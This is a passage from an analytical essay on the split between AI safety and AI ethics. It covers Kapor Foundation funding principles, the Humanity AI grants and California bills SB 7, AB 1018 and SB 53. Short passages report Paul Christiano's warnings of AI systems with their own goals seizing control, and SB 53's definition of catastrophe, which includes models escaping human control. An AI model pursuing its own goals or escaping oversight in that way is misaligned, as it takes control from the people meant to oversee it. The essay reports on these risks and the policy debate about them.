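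Within days, Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and military AI. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity a story that the industry had imposed. Coxon's publicity thus drew some attention to the other side, though a few articles can't show how overall coverage changed.

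Paul Christiano's warning in November was harder to dismiss. He invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

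Paul Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year alone at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Together, the figures imply that such a system, once built, would have roughly a 30 percent chance of taking over within that year.

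Christiano also wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which would be a strange request if this were more advertising. A sceptic could still suspect that it is, because he had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. His numbers are also personal judgements, as Müller and Spielkamp would point out. But their objection to tiny probabilities doesn't apply to an estimate of 10 percent in a year, because at that level the case for prevention rests on people who are already alive.

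### Does talk of extinction make people care less about bias?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news items on one topic (catastrophic risk, present harms or AI's benefits), and a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

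Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised it slightly. In the third study, every group rated AI as more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

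One contrary result came from the second study, in which the extinction headlines reduced the rated seriousness of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and the third, larger study found no such effect. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, but the evidence is clearly against any large effect.

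This evidence is about public concern, however, while Buolamwini's claim is about money and legislative time. A survey respondent can give ten out of ten to both extinction and bias, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't use that time to hear from people who have lost their jobs to faulty software. A few donors and officials make these decisions, and they may not share the public's priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle the question of funding and regulatory attention. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as a refutation of the whole argument.

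Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners have a practical reason to discuss present harms.

### Money and legislative time

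Citing a 2023 overview, Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Kapor and nine other foundations together pledged $200 million in November 2023, for a much wider range of purposes. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is a running total and the second a pledge, but one safety funder could evidently match a whole coalition on the other side of the debate.

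Neither figure can settle whether money was diverted, because that depends on where it would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy's donors might well have spent theirs on global health or pandemics rather than on racial equity in technology. The $200 million pledge came six months after the extinction statement. General alarm about AI may have helped both camps raise money, or the foundations might have pledged more without it.

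The evidence on legislation is mostly about access to legislators. Müller and Spielkamp describe how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The placement shows that a safety funder had access to an important legislator, but not what the forums would have discussed without it.

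Some politicians have resisted the shift. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe. California's legislature has since considered bills on both immediate and catastrophic harms, so lawmakers can at least attend to both.

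The critics have better evidence in company policy. Silva and Oduro examine AI developers' frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards. Most have triggers for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for racial discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. The frameworks show what the companies left out, but they don't show that the companies would have written rules on discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

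### How far apart the fields are

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. They overtook ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period. The ethics share stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent overall but fell at the technical conferences, where most safety papers appear.

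Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. These numbers are low partly because Silva and Oduro usually classed work on social bias as ethics. To account for this, they also checked which vocabulary each paper on race used, whatever its class. Only 3 of the 254 papers on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures themselves cause racial harm. Filters for toxic language, for instance, can work badly for people who speak African American English.

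The same data suggest that safety researchers spend little of their time directly on doomsday scenarios. Only 28 of their papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous abilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about understanding how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. Much of that work is meant to prevent catastrophe eventually, but it can also help with ordinary failures.

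Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one camp, and that most chains of co-authors linking the two camps pass through a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors appear on 58 percent of the shortest chains, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Their better evidence is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. The separation is real but moderate, and these figures don't measure whether one field takes the other's money.

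Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a false binary. They think the stereotypes hide a lot of agreement, for example that companies neglect their responsibilities and that governments should regulate them. They also acknowledge real differences. Safety researchers tend to want the greatest good for the greatest number, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. The biggest disagreement is over how likely it is that someone will build an uncontrollable AI. People who put that chance near zero will see money spent on preventing it as wasted, while people who accept Christiano's estimate would see the risk as the most neglected problem in the world.

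A wider group of experts doesn't divide so neatly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, the centralisation of power came second with 23.5 percent, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6 percent. The centralisation of power is AI Now's main worry, and people in both camps can share it.

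## 2025 and 2026: concentrated power, joint funding and state laws

The Kapor Foundation's 2022 framework was mostly about what governments should do. In 2025 the Foundation published five principles of responsible AI addressed to other foundations. Scott (2025) explained them in *Building a Just AI Future*, on the blog of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises foundations. The center had found that only 10 percent of foundations were helping their grantees use AI, and that half as many focused on ethical AI.

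Scott lists more harms than the framework does, adding lost entry-level jobs, chatbots' effects on mental health, environmental damage from data centres, and disinformation. Neither list includes loss of control over AI. Scott also credits AI with benefits such as earlier cancer diagnosis and better forecasts of where wildfires will spread.

### Five principles for funders

Each principle is a guide to what a foundation should pay for:

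1. Use a "sociotechnical framework". A funder should first identify the social problem, then ask whether AI is a suitable way to solve it, and only then choose between AI projects.
2. Design for social benefit and keep checking the results. The people most affected should be central to the design, and somebody should audit the effects regularly. The checks should extend to the environmental cost of training a model and the treatment of data workers abroad.
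3. Support projects that shift power away from the few companies and investors who now control AI.
4. Promote critical AI literacy. This means computing lessons in schools, and teaching workers, consumers and campaigners how AI affects decisions about loans, jobs and prison.
5. Build collective governance. Funders should pay journalists, researchers and activists to document harm, and campaigners to turn the findings into policy.

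The first principle is probably the most useful in practice, because it gives a funder a reason to turn down a project. For example, a charity that wants a chatbot for tenants facing eviction might do better to hire another lawyer. The principles are less helpful when they conflict, because Scott does not rank them. A tool might catch cancers early but be trained on records whose owners got nothing for them. It would do well on the first principle and badly on the third.

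### From representation to ownership

In her third principle, Scott keeps the framework's concern with representation and calls for people of more varied backgrounds in AI development. But she also criticizes companies for profiting from the work of artists, journalists and ordinary citizens without paying them, and she wants funders to support new ways of owning data and paying for it.

This argument goes well beyond representation, because a company could hire in exact proportion to the population and still take a novelist's books without paying. It also doesn't depend on the poorly supported claim that diverse teams write fairer software.

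But paying for data would be difficult. A large model learns from millions of people's work, and nobody can easily tell how much one song or article contributed to a particular answer. Licence fees might strengthen the richest companies, since they can best afford them. A union or an artists' association could negotiate for its members, which would avoid pricing each work separately. Scott does not commit to any particular scheme, though.

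Her other new concern is lobbying. She writes that large technology companies had invested $325 billion in AI infrastructure that year, and that opponents of AI regulation had spent hundreds of millions of dollars lobbying state and federal governments. The framework was based on the assumption that the main task was to think of good laws. By 2025 the Foundation was also worried that industry money would stop any law from passing, which is why the fifth principle is that foundations should fund campaigners as well as researchers.

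### Mitch Kapor on self-regulation

In *Mitch Kapor: AI Gap-Closing*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, Mitch Kapor suggested that self-regulation by companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would probably fail. According to the show's summary, he thought their incentives to accumulate power and wealth were too strong, and that only outside pressure and oversight would work. He also saw a chance to avoid the mistakes people had made with social media and the early internet.

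Many safety advocates would agree, and Anthropic concedes part of the point. In a September 2025 letter supporting SB 53, a California bill on catastrophic risk, it warned that without the law laboratories might have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete (reprinted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Brauner and Chan had similarly blamed competition. Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, also made the comparison with social media in a letter to the governor, sent with 22 other groups, many of them concerned with children's safety.

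The two diagnoses still lead to different remedies. If the problem is competition, a law that makes every large laboratory disclose its risks helps a great deal, because none of them loses business by being open. If the problem is accumulated power, such a law does little, because a company can publish excellent safety reports and still control a technology that everyone else depends on.

### Humanity AI

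The Foundation's largest joint commitment is Humanity AI, which it launched in October 2025 with nine other foundations: Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and Siegel. They promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation lists five priorities, and each funder agreed to make grants in at least one:

- democracy, including the protection of rights and freedoms
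- education
- humanities and culture, including the protection of artists' work from theft
- labour and the economy, where the aim is for AI to improve people's work and not replace them
- security

The announcement's examples for security, the topic that sounds closest to the safety camp's concerns, are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. It mentions risks to national security elsewhere.

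The Kapor Foundation's share is not public. It is probably less than the $50 million each funder would give in an equal split, since Ford alone has an endowment of $16 billion. Kapor's influence may be greater than its share of the funding, because Mitch Kapor sits on the steering committee.

Most of the $500 million may never be pooled. Each foundation makes its own grants in the agreed areas, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors also manages a pooled fund, which announced its first grants in May 2026. The Ford Foundation put the total for those grants at more than $18 million, but $10 million was for an open call planned for the summer, so only $8 million had recipients.

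Ten organisations received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, DAIR and TechEquity, as well as the Pulitzer Center, which will train journalists to report on AI, and Student Defense, which will write guidance for colleges with few resources. The remaining $3 million is for AI Civics, a project led by the research group Data & Society. It will begin with public library discussions about how communities can influence how AI is built and used.

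None of the grant descriptions mentions catastrophic risk. The closest are probably those for the Council on Foreign Relations, which will work on "consequential AI issues", and the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and campaigners. Either organization could take up the subject. The foundations' separate grants, which are not on the list of pooled grants, could also cover it.

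Kapor believes well-chosen projects can make a difference without matching what the big laboratories spend. Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is about one dollar for every $3,250 that Scott says the large companies put into infrastructure in 2025. Its funding is closer to the amount spent on lobbying, since both run to hundreds of millions of dollars, but American tax law restricts private foundations from paying for lobbying, so they cannot simply pay for equal influence.

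### Who builds and who benefits, as a school subject

Scott's fourth principle has a practical counterpart in the Kapor Foundation's guide for schools, *Responsible AI and Tech Justice for K12 Education* (2026), which first came out in 2024 and was substantially updated in September 2026. In the first of its six components, students examine who designs AI products and how, who invests in them, and who benefits when people adopt them. These questions are close to the test Mitch Kapor applies to start-ups.

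A class studying a homework chatbot could therefore begin by looking at the company's staff and shareholders before using the chatbot. Later components cover AI's good and bad effects on society, students' own use of AI, and how data is collected and interpreted. The guide includes sample questions for different ages and now names six competencies: algorithmic awareness, data fluency, ethical design, environmental consciousness, human-centred agency and dynamics of power.

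The Foundation also insists that AI literacy needs a grounding in computer science. It argues that students who learn only to use AI tools will not be able to build or evaluate them. This warning is sensible when schools are under pressure to adopt AI quickly, but the guide's summary contains no evidence that students with this grounding judge AI products better.

The sixth component includes an "individual and collective right to refusal", so students learn that a person or a community may decide not to use a system. Few AI courses that begin with a product would include this. Teaching this right is easier than exercising it. A student can close a chatbot, but a job applicant usually can't stop an employer from running a CV through screening software without a legal right to refuse.

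### The Federal Reserve comes to Oakland

On 28 September 2026, Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the opening keynote of Oakland Tech Week. The Kapor Center co-hosted the event, according to *Fed Governor Cook to Give Update on AI and the Economy* (2026). In the official text, *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy* (2026), Cook begins by thanking "Freada and Mitch" for their introduction.

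Cook's main message was that AI is pushing prices up for now. In *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, Irwin (2026) reports that she expected higher productivity to bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", but too late to offset the broader price pressure building in 2026. AI was therefore delaying inflation's return to the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target.

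Cook separated two kinds of price rise. Chips, computers and software had become more expensive because so much spending had moved to AI, and she expected this to ease as suppliers caught up. She thought the central bank should mostly leave these prices alone because its tools are too blunt to target one industry. She was more worried about costs spreading. Builders of data centres compete with everybody else for construction workers and electricity, which may raise prices even for families that never use AI.

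Cook saw only limited evidence of widespread disruption to jobs. This counts against Scott's concern about entry-level workers but doesn't refute it, because young people in a few occupations could struggle badly without much effect on national figures. Cook was speaking for herself, and hosting her does not commit the Kapor Center to her forecast.

The Federal Reserve's task force on AI illustrates the concentration of influence that worries Scott. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, set it up to recommend by the end of 2026 how the bank should take AI into account. Irwin names three members: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work with Anthropic. All three know the subject well and have ties to companies or investors with a great deal at stake in it.

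### Two California bills on automated decisions

State legislation is where the Kapor organisations have taken their most specific positions. In 2025 they supported two California bills on automated decision systems.

AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers important decisions about matters such as housing, health care, jobs and credit. According to a letter of 15 April 2025 published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), the bill would require developers and users of a system to test it for discrimination before using it on the public, and an independent third party would verify the tests. People would be told when a system was helping to make an important decision about them, and would get an explanation afterwards. They could also opt out, correct wrong information and appeal.

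The opt-out is close to the right of refusal in the schools guide, and the independent tests would put the framework's call for audits into law. The bill also ties the tests to existing discrimination law, which gives auditors a starting point for choosing a definition of fairness. Patrick Armstrong, the Kapor Center's vice president for technology policy, signed the letter. The letter describes lending models as twice as likely to refuse Black applicants as white ones with the same finances, a doubtful figure that is larger than the gap the Foundation's framework had reported.

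SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was narrower, covering only work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation published a letter dated 3 October asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it (EFF, 2025). The bill would require employers to tell workers before using such software for employment decisions. A human would have to review any use of the software to discipline or fire someone, or to cut a gig worker off from an app, and would need other evidence to support the decision. Workers could also see a year of their own data.

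The letter gives examples of what the supporters wanted to prevent. Amazon delivery drivers reported being fired over traffic jams and locked apartment buildings, and nurses who find shifts through apps reported losing access because they were ill or their car broke down. In a national survey of managers, 20 percent said they let software make final decisions about workers without human input. Armstrong signed again, this time for Kapor Center Advocacy, alongside several dozen unions and campaign groups.

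The review requirement did not cover hiring, so it would have done little for an applicant like Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday. AB 1018 would do more for him because it covers employment generally and puts duties on the software's developer as well as the employer.

Neither bill became law in 2025. Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October, objecting that its notice rules would apply even to harmless tools. AB 1018 passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, and Bauer-Kahan held it over to the 2026 session.

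### Two California bills on catastrophe

California had meanwhile been debating SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee the rules. The penalty for a first offence could have been up to 10 percent of what the developer spent on computing to train the model.

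Newsom vetoed SB 1047 as well. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53, he agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster but objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". An AI ethics campaigner could have made the same objection. A year later, he also vetoed SB 7, which dealt with exactly such decisions.

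Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Its strictest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The bill also protects employee whistleblowers and sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

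The September committee analysis shows that the bill no longer required independent audits, which had been due to start in 2030, and that its maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

The definition of catastrophic risk shows how little the law overlaps with AB 1018. The risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A hiring program that wrongly rejected 100,000 people over several years would not qualify, however much income they lost.

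The bill about catastrophe passed and the ones about present harms did not, but the burden each bill imposed explains this better than the distraction argument does. SB 7 would have put duties on employers throughout the state, while SB 53 mainly requires a handful of very rich companies to publish things that several of them already publish. SB 1047 was also about catastrophe, but it would have required far more of those companies, and it failed.

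SB 53 also counts against the suspicion that safety laws exist to protect large companies from small competitors. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which wanted changes to the bill, objected that it exempted smaller developers even though a small company could also build a dangerous model.

### Who supported what

The official list of SB 53's supporters includes groups from both camps, among them the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Anthropic, the state's main union federation and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance. No Kapor organisation is on the list. This doesn't show where the Kapor organisations stood, because a group can favour a bill without registering its support, and the committee warned that some positions might be out of date.

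TechEquity Action, the political arm of the Kapor Foundation's partner TechEquity, supported both kinds of law. It signed the letters supporting AB 1018 and SB 7, and it is listed as a supporter of SB 53. At least four other signatories of the AB 1018 letter also backed SB 53: Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media, Economic Security California Action and the California branch of the service workers' union SEIU.
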